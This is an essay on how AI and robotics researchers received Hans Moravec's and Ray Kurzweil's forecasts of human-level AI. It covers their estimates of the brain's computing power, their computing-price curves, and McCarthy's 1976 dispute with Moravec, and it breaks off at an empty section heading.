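# How AI and robotics researchers received Hans Moravec's and Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of human-level AI

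## Who Moravec and Kurzweil were, and who judged them

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil are best known for using the growth of computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive, meaning a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Moravec is a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. Kurzweil is an inventor and businessman who built reading machines, music synthesizers and speech recognizers. Between them, they published five books on the subject from 1988 to 2005. Both reasoned from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and from longer trends in the price of computation. Both also predicted that people would copy their minds into computers and that machines would surpass their makers.

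Researchers in AI and robotics read these books, and a fair number of them responded in print or in public. Moravec was a fellow researcher, while Kurzweil was an engineer who usually worked for himself and whose products they knew.

### Moravec at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon

Moravec arrived at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1971 and stayed nine years. One of his two thesis advisors was John McCarthy, who had coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" and directed the laboratory. For his thesis, Moravec worked with the Stanford Cart, a vehicle carrying a television camera. The camera sent pictures to a large computer, which found the obstacles, planned a path to a goal and sent steering commands back to the vehicle. The Cart took about five hours to cross a cluttered course, according to his curriculum vitae, Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans P. Moravec*.

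McCarthy (1980), in a letter recommending Moravec to Carnegie Mellon, wrote that computer scientists had pursued this goal for almost twenty years and that Moravec's program was the first to reach it among ordinary objects, though five hours seems slow now. He credited Moravec with "outstanding qualifications as a researcher in computer science, especially in its applied aspects". Recommendation letters tend to be generous, and McCarthy was Moravec's advisor, but his claim that the program was first is specific. He also praised Moravec's work on "skyhooks", orbiting cables that would lift cargo off a planet's surface, so at least in 1980, an interest in speculative engineering counted in Moravec's favor.

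Moravec directed Carnegie Mellon's Mobile Robot Laboratory from 1980 to 2005 and rose from research scientist to research professor. His best-known technical work there was the occupancy grid, which divides the space around a robot into cells and stores the probability that each contains something solid. This lets a robot combine many poor sonar or camera readings into a usable map. He published at the field's main conferences and in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, the journal of the electrical engineers' society. NASA, the US Navy's research office and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded him. Two of the grants, one with Raj Reddy and one with Takeo Kanade, both leading figures at Carnegie Mellon, were worth $2 million each.

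The CV that Carnegie Mellon University hosts also documents Moravec's second career, writing and speaking about intelligent machines. He wrote a memo titled "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" in 1975, thirteen years before his first book on the subject, and took his ideas to the science-fiction magazine *Analog* in 1979. He spoke at science-fiction conventions and advised the makers of *Robocop II*. In 1988, the year Harvard University Press published *Mind Children*, he published a set of essays elsewhere under the title "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction". In 1990 he debated two of AI's best-known critics, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He seems to have kept his place in the university despite all this, and he taught a twelve-lecture "Mind Children" seminar there in 1996 and again in 1997. Colleagues who rejected his forecasts could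 not easily say that he didn't know how hard robotics was, but they could fairly say that steering a cart around chairs does not qualify anyone to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

### Kurzweil the inventor

Kurzweil came to AI through Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He began corresponding with Minsky in high school and, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Raymond Kurzweil*, chose MIT partly for that reason. He earned a bachelor's degree there in 1970, then went into business and held no academic post.

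Kurzweil's central invention was the Kurzweil Reading Machine of 1976, built for blind people. A flatbed scanner read each page line by line, and software recognized the characters in any typeface. The machine then used stored rules to pronounce each word through a synthesizer, all in 64 kilobytes of memory. Stevie Wonder was an early user, and his suggestions led Kurzweil to develop the K250 of 1983, a keyboard that reproduced the sound of a grand piano and other acoustic instruments. Kurzweil's speech recognition systems followed later in the decade.

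Whether all this made Kurzweil an AI researcher depends on how broadly one defines the field. He worked on pattern recognition, which means getting machines to identify letters, sounds or images. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, explains in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* that pattern recognition had long been a largely separate community, often housed in engineering schools. The leading AI laboratories of the 1970s and 1980s preferred programs that reasoned with symbols and explicit rules, and they took pattern recognition less seriously, although that approach later prevailed.

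Computer scientists honored Kurzweil all the same. Curlie, a web directory, lists among his prizes the Grace Murray Hopper Award from the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing. Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's employer, gave him its top science prize, the Dickson Prize in Science, for 1994–95, four years after he published his first book of forecasts. The prize goes to the person the university judges to have made the most progress in science, including engineering and computer science, in the United States that year. The astronomer Vera Rubin won the year before Kurzweil and the geneticist Leland Hartwell the year after. Carnegie Mellon's *Past Winners* lists a university beside most winners' names, but Kurzweil Technologies beside his.

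Kurzweil's honors are good evidence that he could make difficult technology work and sell it. It would be a stretch to read them as approval of his forecasts, and they don't settle whether he could predict when human-level AI would arrive. He received the National Medal of Technology in 1999 for "pioneering achievements in computer science, such as voice recognition", and the citation also mentions the benefits for disabled people (Infoplease, *1999 National Medal of Technology Recipients*). When the journalist Jacob Weisberg introduced Kurzweil to an audience in 2000, he called him "an inventor and an author" and listed his machines, four companies and prizes, but no research papers (Weisberg 2000, *Information Technology Symposium*). In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie granted that Kurzweil's genius was beyond dispute but criticized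 his predictions in detail.

### The five books

Several of the forecasts below refer to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

- 1988: Moravec, in *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press), forecast machines equal to people within forty years, in perception and movement as well as in reasoning.
- 1990: Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (MIT Press) put the date by which no reasonable expert would doubt that computers can pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070.
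- 1999: Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (Viking) had computers overtaking the brain in raw computing power in about 2020, as Tech Monitor reported at the time, and people copying their minds into computers by the 2030s, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*.
- 1999: Moravec's *Robot* (Oxford University Press; his CV gives November 1998) forecast useful mobile robots within about a decade and full machine intelligence by the middle of the century.
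- 2005: Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (Viking) forecast a machine passing the Turing test by 2029, and a "singularity", a period of technological change fast enough to transform human life, in about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument behind both dates.

Kurzweil's forecasts grew bolder over time, while Moravec's grew more cautious. In 1990 Kurzweil gave a window fifty years wide, and by 2005 he had narrowed it to a single deadline near its early end. Moravec's forecast of forty years, counted from 1988, pointed to 2028, but in July 2000 he gave a talk with "full intelligence by 2050" in its title. The comparison is rough because the milestones are not quite the same.

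*The Age of Intelligent Machines* differs from the other four because researchers helped to write it. It had 23 contributors besides Kurzweil, and the Association of American Publishers named it the most outstanding computer science book of 1990 (Publishers Weekly, 1992). The contributors included Minsky; Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon, who co-wrote some of the first AI programs; and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, the sociologist Sherry Turkle and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also wrote essays. They all wrote about their own subjects, such as how to interpret the Turing test or what expert systems were good for, so their essays don't imply that they endorsed Kurzweil's dates. But their participation suggests that in 1990 some of the most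 eminent people in AI were content to appear beside him. Ten years later Hofstadter invited speakers to a public symposium at Stanford on whether the forecasts should be believed.

Kurzweil's own chapter on the Turing test is more careful than his later reputation would suggest. Kurzweil, in *Passing the Turing Test*, laid out four levels:

1. Programs match people in a few narrow areas, such as playing chess or diagnosing an illness.
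2. Programs match or beat people in a wide variety of tasks, and society relies on them.
3. A single system arguably passes the full test, but experts dispute the method.
4. Nobody who knows the field doubts that computers can pass.

Kurzweil placed 1990 at the first level and expected the second around the end of the century. He thought claims of the third would begin in the 2000s and be disputed for several decades. He drafted a news story about such a claim, in which Minsky complains that the judge knew too little about AI and Dreyfus dismisses the result as the usual hype. Because Kurzweil predicted his peers' skepticism along with the technology, the third level is hard to test, since objections from researchers would count as part of the forecast coming true. The fourth level is easier to test because it requires the objections to stop.

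### The field in 1988

AI researchers had made similar forecasts before, and had come to regret them. In 1960 Herbert Simon, Newell's longtime collaborator, wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". In 1967 Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be "substantially" solved within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and concluded that later writers often exaggerate the hype. Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in many kinds of work, and Minsky denied having made the most notorious forecast, a promise in *Life* magazine of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Opinion was also more divided than later accounts suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected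 adult human-level machines within twenty years, 32 percent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 percent later than that. But the early optimism had plainly failed, and Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. When heavy funding returned in the early 1980s, it went to expert systems for narrow commercial jobs.

AI funding then fell again. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how DARPA dropped its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and how the expert-systems industry collapsed soon afterward. *Mind Children* came out during this downturn, in October 1988. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, between 1995 and 2010. Funders also began to demand measurable results. *The Benchmarking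 Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces this change to DARPA's adoption in the late 1980s of the Common Task Framework, under which research groups worked on one concrete problem with shared data and an evaluator scored their programs on examples the programs had never seen. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered an earlier era of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no deliverables. One of them summed up the agency's attitude after 2001 as "show me the metrics". Some insiders disliked the narrower focus. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained of a "retreat into specialized subproblems", and Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995) argued that the field was about to return to programs of general, humanlike competence. But researchers who wanted grants in the 1990s needed datasets and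 scores, which a forecast for 2030 could not provide.

### Who counts as a peer

Nobody in these years forecast AI for a living, so Moravec and Kurzweil had no exact peers. Their nearest peers were AI researchers, roboticists and other computer scientists, who could judge whether the missing programs were close. Philosophers belong in the group too, partly because editors chose them as reviewers. The *New York Review of Books* assigned *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to John Searle, and the *New York Times* assigned both men's 1999 books to Colin McGinn. Moravec replied to both reviewers by letter. Philosophers of mind have authority on whether a computer could be conscious, but rather less on what robots will be able to do by 2040.

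Some of the judges had close ties to Moravec or Kurzweil. McCarthy, who refereed the manuscript of *Mind Children*, had supervised Moravec's doctorate, and Minsky had known Kurzweil since Kurzweil was a teenager.

Their verdicts survive in several forms, each with its own weakness. Referees are likely to be frank because they write for a publisher rather than the public, but few of their reports ever become public. Book reviews are plentiful, though reviewers often had to cover two or three books in a page. Articles in research journals are more closely argued but scarcer. The record of the Stanford symposium of April 2000 is especially valuable because the speakers had to answer one another. Interviews record opinions that nobody would have bothered to publish, sometimes many years after the event.

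All of these sources overrepresent people who cared enough to respond. They omit researchers who found *Mind Children* silly and ignored it, or who agreed with it but were too busy to write about it. A survey could have filled the gap, but Muehlhauser knew of no poll of experts on the timing of human-level AI between one in 1972 and another in 2005, the year Kurzweil's last book on the list came out. So for the whole period in which these books appeared, there is no good way to check the published reactions against what the rest of the field believed.

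## How the two forecasts were calculated

Moravec and Kurzweil both estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs, then extended a chart of computer prices to find the year when an affordable machine would perform as many. That year is the date of hardware parity. Human-level AI also needs the right programs, and much of the later argument about what the two men predicted comes from confusing its date with the date of hardware parity.

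### Moravec's retina estimate

Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, when he found that Stanford's mainframe was far too slow for even simple vision in real time. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and estimated that the brain performed about a trillion operations per second (10^12). AI researchers' computers at the time performed about a million. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he sold to *Analog*, he argued that engineers could close this millionfold gap in ten years by wiring together a million of the new microprocessors, at a cost of a few billion dollars.

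For *Mind Children* he started again from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina is part of the brain, biologists can study it in living animals, and its job is simple enough that roboticists had already written programs to do something similar. Moravec set out the calculation most fully in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998):

1. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina renews these reports about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
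2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

In 1988 Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume. He multiplied the retina's billion operations per second by only 10,000, which gave 10 trillion (10^13) for the brain. He later switched to volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

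Each figure is an estimate of the computing power needed to run an efficient program that does the brain's job. The later one works out to 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed that programmers could instead imitate what a thousand neurons achieve together, much as a vision program finds edges without copying the retina's cells. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he called scaling up from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation", to be used until there was a better method.

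Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power mainly against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought this fitted well, since Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. The check is weak evidence, because nobody had measured that efficiency, and if Deep Blue had won with a tenth of the power, one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

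### The curve of computing per dollar

To turn the estimate into a date, Moravec charted how much computing power, in MIPS, $1,000 bought, using data on 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The figure rose a thousandfold by 1940 with mechanical calculators, and another millionfold by 1980 with electronic computers. The doubling time fell from two years after World War II to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s.

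In *Mind Children*, Moravec concluded that, at the existing rate of improvement, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would match it by 2030. In 1998 he raised his estimate of the computing needed tenfold, to 100 million MIPS, but still expected home computers to reach it before 2030 because prices had fallen faster than he had allowed for. By his count, an individual AI program had about 500 MIPS to work with in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there would take between 17 and 18 doublings. That would happen by about 2016 at one doubling a year, or by about 2033 at one every two years.

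Moravec also had to explain why the curve would continue. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips approached three micrometers, experienced engineers had warned that heat, impurities and crowded wiring would soon end the progress. Instead, it sped up, and Moravec expected similar warnings from 1996 to be wrong too. He thought existing methods would keep working for about another decade and named possible successors, mainly switches that exploit quantum effects and work better as they shrink. The engineers' earlier mistake is only modest evidence that the 1996 warnings were wrong, but Moravec's forecast needed just three more decades of growth.

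### Kurzweil's neuron count

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity from its parts. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and an assumed 200 calculations per second per connection. The result was 2×10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's estimate of the year before. Kurzweil considered his own figure conservatively high.

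Kurzweil then started from specialized neural-network chips. In 1997, $2,000 worth of them performed about 2 billion connection calculations per second. Doubling that every year for 23 years gives roughly 2×10^16 in 2020. He got 2025 for an ordinary $1,000 personal computer by the same reasoning, but preferred 2020 because he expected most computing to consist of neural connection calculations by then.

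By 2005, when *The Singularity Is Near* appeared, Kurzweil had changed his method. He adopted Moravec's retina calculation and added two other estimates. Lloyd Watts, a researcher who had built working models of parts of the human hearing system, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which gives about 10^14 for the whole brain. Scaling up from a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum gave 10^15. Kurzweil rounded up to 10^16 to be safe. He took the agreement among the estimates as corroboration. It provides some, but all three estimates assume that a well-understood region is typical of the rest of the brain.

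In the same chapter, Kurzweil reused his older multiplication of neurons, connections and firing rates, this time to count the signals passing between neurons. He allowed 1,000 calculations to simulate each signal in detail, which gives 10^19 calculations per second. He thought this might be necessary for mind uploading, which aims to copy a particular person.

### The law of accelerating returns

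Kurzweil trusted the curve because of what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially and that the exponential rate itself rises. In Scientific American he presented it as a property of any evolutionary process, in which the time between important events shortens as order increases. His evidence from computing was that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. He saw Moore's law as part of a longer trend that ran through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before the integrated circuit, and he expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next.

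He gave the mathematics in an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t)

This is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. He then let the resources spent on computing, N, grow exponentially as well, and made the growth of knowledge proportional to N times V:

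N = c₃ exp(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV, so W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)]

Now the doubling time keeps shrinking. The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that twice the computing power yields new knowledge twice as fast. If ideas instead get harder to find, so that W increases at a rate proportional to some power of W below one, even the first model gives growth slower than exponential. The only other powers of W that Kurzweil worked out were those above one, which lead to infinite knowledge at a finite date. He set these aside because matter and energy are apparently finite, so his singularity is not a mathematical one.

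He also fitted a formula to twentieth-century machines, in which $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second. The doubling time on this curve is about four years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.7 years in 2045. The curve reaches 10^16 calculations per second, equivalent to one human brain, around 2023.

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 because he expected the computers made that year to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which he judged a profound enough change to deserve the name. He put humanity at 10 billion brains of 10^16 calculations per second each, or 10^26 in total. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy that much capacity and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. The choice of threshold is subjective, and on his formula a threshold of a million would bring the date forward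 by about seven years. The book isn't quite consistent about the timing, since the formula in its appendix gives 2049 as the year when $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second.

### How little the brain estimate matters

The highest of these estimates of the computing power needed to do the brain's work is 2,000 times the lowest, a difference of only about 11 doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every year, that gap moves the date of hardware parity by about 11 years. If it doubles every two years, the gap moves the date by about 22 years.

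| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings above the 1988 estimate | Hardware parity for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 0 | by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 3.3 | before 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2×10^16 | 11 | about 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 10 | 2020 to 2025 |

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power to be far higher than Moravec did, but he gave earlier dates because he assumed that computers would improve faster. Moravec's two dates from 1988 imply that computing power doubles about every 18 months. At that rate, computers would not have matched Kurzweil's 1999 estimate of the brain's power until the mid-2040s.

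Kurzweil made the same defense publicly in 2000, in a symposium discussion moderated by Weisberg. Another speaker, Edward Rothstein, suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil answered that a thousandfold error would delay his forecast by nine years, a millionfold error by seventeen, and a billionfold error by twenty-six. By 2005 he had lowered these delays to about eight, fifteen and twenty-one years. With a steady doubling every year, they would be ten, twenty and thirty years, and with a doubling every two years, twice as long. His reply was broadly right, but the delays were this short because he assumed that growth would speed up.

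The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar result from a higher figure. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) took 10^17 operations per second as an upper bound for simulating the brain neuron by neuron. Supercomputers would reach that speed in 2015 if computing power doubled every 12 months and in 2024 if it doubled every 18. Later work hasn't changed the estimates much. A report from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave a best guess of around 10^15 for running one type of brain model, which lies between Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's.

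### Hardware parity and human-level AI

Kurzweil gave separate dates for the hardware and the software. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected the hardware to be available for $1,000 by around 2020 and thought the software would take "about a decade longer", which fits his date of 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test. In Edge's *The Singularity* he said that many observers accepted the hardware forecast but that the software forecast was more controversial. He expected to get the software largely by working out how the brain works. Progress on that is harder to chart than the price of a chip, so the extra decade is much less certain than the hardware date. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has also repeatedly described 2029 as the year by which AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That is a stronger claim than passing a test by typed conversation.

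Moravec tied the dates together on purpose, because he believed that computing power set the pace of AI. McCarthy, his old advisor, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec replied that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because research groups had less money for each machine and bought cheaper ones. When the power available for AI began doubling yearly in about 1990, he wrote, programs that had seemed hopeless started to work. By his account, a program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, track a complex gray patch with 10, and follow a road with 100.

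This is decent evidence that vision needed faster machines, but weaker evidence that faster machines would be enough for everything else. Moravec himself allowed some delay. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he projected humanlike competence in $1,000 computers in forty years, or about 2038, roughly a decade after hardware parity. That same spring, he wrote more loosely to one commentator of working patiently "towards AI around 2020".

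Decades later, people disagreed about what Moravec had predicted in 1988. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, wrote an imagined dialogue that opens with Moravec predicting strong AI in about 2010, the date *Mind Children* had given for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer. Commenters objected that Moravec had not made this prediction. They pointed to a section of *Mind Children* headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, although one thought even this referred only to computing power.

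Moravec's own accounts support the commenters. He had earlier predicted human competence on multimillion-dollar computers within twenty years, but by the mid-1980s he no longer expected anyone to buy AI researchers a supercomputer. In the preface to *Robot*, he wrote that *Mind Children* had therefore "rescheduled" humanlike performance for $10,000 personal computers in forty years. He made the same economic argument in his 1998 paper, writing that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to create one artificial person when millions of real people were available for less. So the date before 2010 was for hardware that Moravec didn't expect AI researchers to get.

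The mistake about the date does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that when human-level AI arrives depends on three things: how much computing is available, how fast knowledge of intelligence advances, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph for the first and almost nothing for the other two. Yudkowsky also thought that people who understood intelligence well could build a mind with less computing than the brain uses, so human-level AI could arrive before computers match the brain.

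### What a critic could attack

The *Journal of Transhumanism*, which published Moravec's 1998 paper, also ran comments on it with his replies. Transhumanists hope to improve human beings through technology, so this was a friendly audience, but the commentators found most of the weak points. The forecasts rest on at least these assumptions:

- The retina is typical of the brain. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist, doubted it, because the retina is flat, highly optimized and unusually regular. His own rough count of signals between columns of cells in the cortex came to 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He also argued that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and concluded that Moravec's estimate was too low, though a smaller multiplier would in fact make it too high. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would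 use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with.
- Nothing important happens inside the cells. Paul Hughes suggested that microtubules, the tiny scaffolding inside neurons, might take part in the computation and raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec had a good answer: he had measured what the whole retina achieves, so whatever its cells contain was already included. Kurzweil's 1999 count is more exposed, because it starts from the connections.
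- Computing keeps getting cheaper. For hardware parity, the old pace or even a somewhat slower one would do. Kurzweil's 2045 needs the pace to quicken. If $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second in 2023, reaching 10^26 takes another 33 doublings, which would end in about 2056 at one a year and about 2089 at one every two years.
- AI has to wait for cheap machines. David Villa asked why nobody would spend $20 million just to prove that human-level AI was possible. Moravec replied that the real cost would be hundreds of millions and that too few people with money thought it would pay off. A government or company that changed its mind could therefore have upset his schedule in the early direction.
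- The computing needed to run a mind is the computing that matters. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions written partly by AI models, includes the point that modern AI often spends enormous computing power on training so that the finished system is cheap to run. Moravec had seen the distinction. In 1998 he imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, training programs to be copied into many robots. But he based his date on the robot's computer alone.
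- Computing power is what holds AI back. Both men's dates for human-level AI depend on this one, though Kurzweil allowed extra time for software.

Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, challenged that last assumption most strongly in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). He noted that Moravec's success stories, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought speed was the limit there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, which faster chips would not necessarily help with. Moravec answered that those researchers had made a "giant mistake" in copying only the conscious surface of thought. He said most of intelligence is unconscious and needs huge computing power as well as huge amounts of knowledge. When Hanson asked whether gathering the knowledge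 would keep pace with the hardware, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but he still thought computing power was the limit under existing conditions.

He then offered a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would reach human-level AI in year 20, when an ordinary computer reached 100 million MIPS. If the funder dismissed all but ten and spent the savings on supercomputers, the hardware would be ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model needed to include how many trials the work required and how that depended on the number of researchers. Without those figures, it could be used to predict when the hardware would be ready, but not whether the researchers would have completed enough trials by then.

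Wlodzislaw Duch, who ran a computational intelligence laboratory in Poland, objected that speed was "just one necessary condition". He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make and had achieved little. Moravec replied that a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, and nobody expects a mouse to reason like a person, while AI's computers had fallen short of the brain by a factor of a hundred million. That is a strong reason to think the old machines were too small, but it leaves open how long people would need to write the programs once machines were large enough. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, calculated that adding less than $6,000 worth of programmable chips to a good desktop computer would let it match Deep Blue and do more than play chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level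 AI already existed in 1998, and the rest was "merely" a small matter of programming.

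## Mind Children, 1988: McCarthy's report, the reviews and Weizenbaum's charge

Moravec and McCarthy were already arguing about whether computing power sets the pace of AI when Moravec was a graduate student. Moravec told an interviewer in 2026 that this disagreement was his main reason for writing books and speaking in public, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the interview.

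### The quarrel over raw power

Moravec (1976) argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, which his CV dates to 1975, that if blind evolution had arrived at intelligence more than once, engineers should be able to build it too. He wrote that octopuses and people descend separately from something like a hydra, which had only a primitive net of nerves. Yet octopuses learn quickly, and one was filmed pulling the cork out of a fishbowl to get at a lobster. Birds evolved some of their intelligence in parts of the brain that mammals lack.

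Moravec blamed their failure so far on the millionfold gap between computers and the brain. He compared AI with early aviation, in which inventors with weak steam engines struggled to leave the ground. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote, and engineers could then improve the wings by experiment. He claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but could not run them, so they spent their time looking for efficient methods that might not exist.

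Moravec ends the essay with a section headed "Bombast", on why his colleagues did not agree. He suspected that some kept quiet because funders might conclude that AI was impractical. Others, in his view, were snobs who wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics. They hoped to discover a few laws of intelligence, after which building the machine would be trivial. Moravec wondered where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had started by looking for the universal laws of rocket construction. McCarthy seems an obvious target of this passage, although Moravec thanks him in the acknowledgments.

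McCarthy (1976) replied within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, and doubted the essay's conclusions. He thought the field's current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

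McCarthy also used Moravec's own estimates to argue that computer speed was not the only obstacle to human-level vision. Moravec had estimated that one simple operation on a million-pixel image, such as subtracting the local average brightness, would take Stanford's computer 160 seconds, and that human vision applies about a thousand such operations to each image. McCarthy calculated from these figures that the computer would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one image fully. A newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy reasoned that if he lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision on a single picture, though slowly.

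This is the best argument in the exchange. The essay contains part of an answer, which is that fast machines let researchers compare many schemes by experiment. Someone who waits 44 hours for each result gets fewer than 200 tries a year. But accepting that answer means giving up the claim that the solutions were already known.

McCarthy and Moravec disagreed less than their slogans suggest. McCarthy shared what he called the essay's "general optimism" and conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power. In Huxiu's retelling, Moravec remembers McCarthy insisting that a 1-MIPS mainframe from the 1960s would be enough once McCarthy's research program was complete. That is close to what McCarthy wrote in 1976, but it omits his concession about the shortest path and his doubt about vision.

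### Moravec's paradox

Vision was the weak point in McCarthy's position, and Moravec knew it from experience. In *Mind Children* he described the pattern now called Moravec's paradox: computers do well at things people find hard, such as chess and proving theorems, and badly at things people and animals do without effort, such as seeing, walking and picking up objects. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for the New Yorker, Leithauser (1989) pointed out that it was easier to teach a robot to play expert chess than to move the pieces.

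Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the parts of the brain that do this are large and highly refined. Deliberate reasoning is a recent addition, "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and works only because the older parts support it. Reasoning feels harder than seeing because people are not very good at it, whereas the work of seeing is unconscious.

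Moravec suggested that the sensory and motor parts of the brain might have a million times the effective computing power of the conscious part. On his 1988 estimate for the whole brain, the conscious part would need only about 10 MIPS, which a good computer of the time could supply. So McCarthy could be right that existing machines were fast enough for reasoning and still be badly wrong about human-level AI as a whole. Moravec wrote in a later essay, *ripples and puddles*, that the idea that hardware is already sufficient can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

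The paradox is a strong argument that robots needed faster computers, but a weaker one that faster computers were the main thing missing. Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience about how the world works and how to survive in it. A faster chip doesn't supply that knowledge. Somebody has to write it into a program or find a way for the program to learn it, which is close to what McCarthy meant when he said the field lacked ideas.

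### McCarthy's report to Harvard

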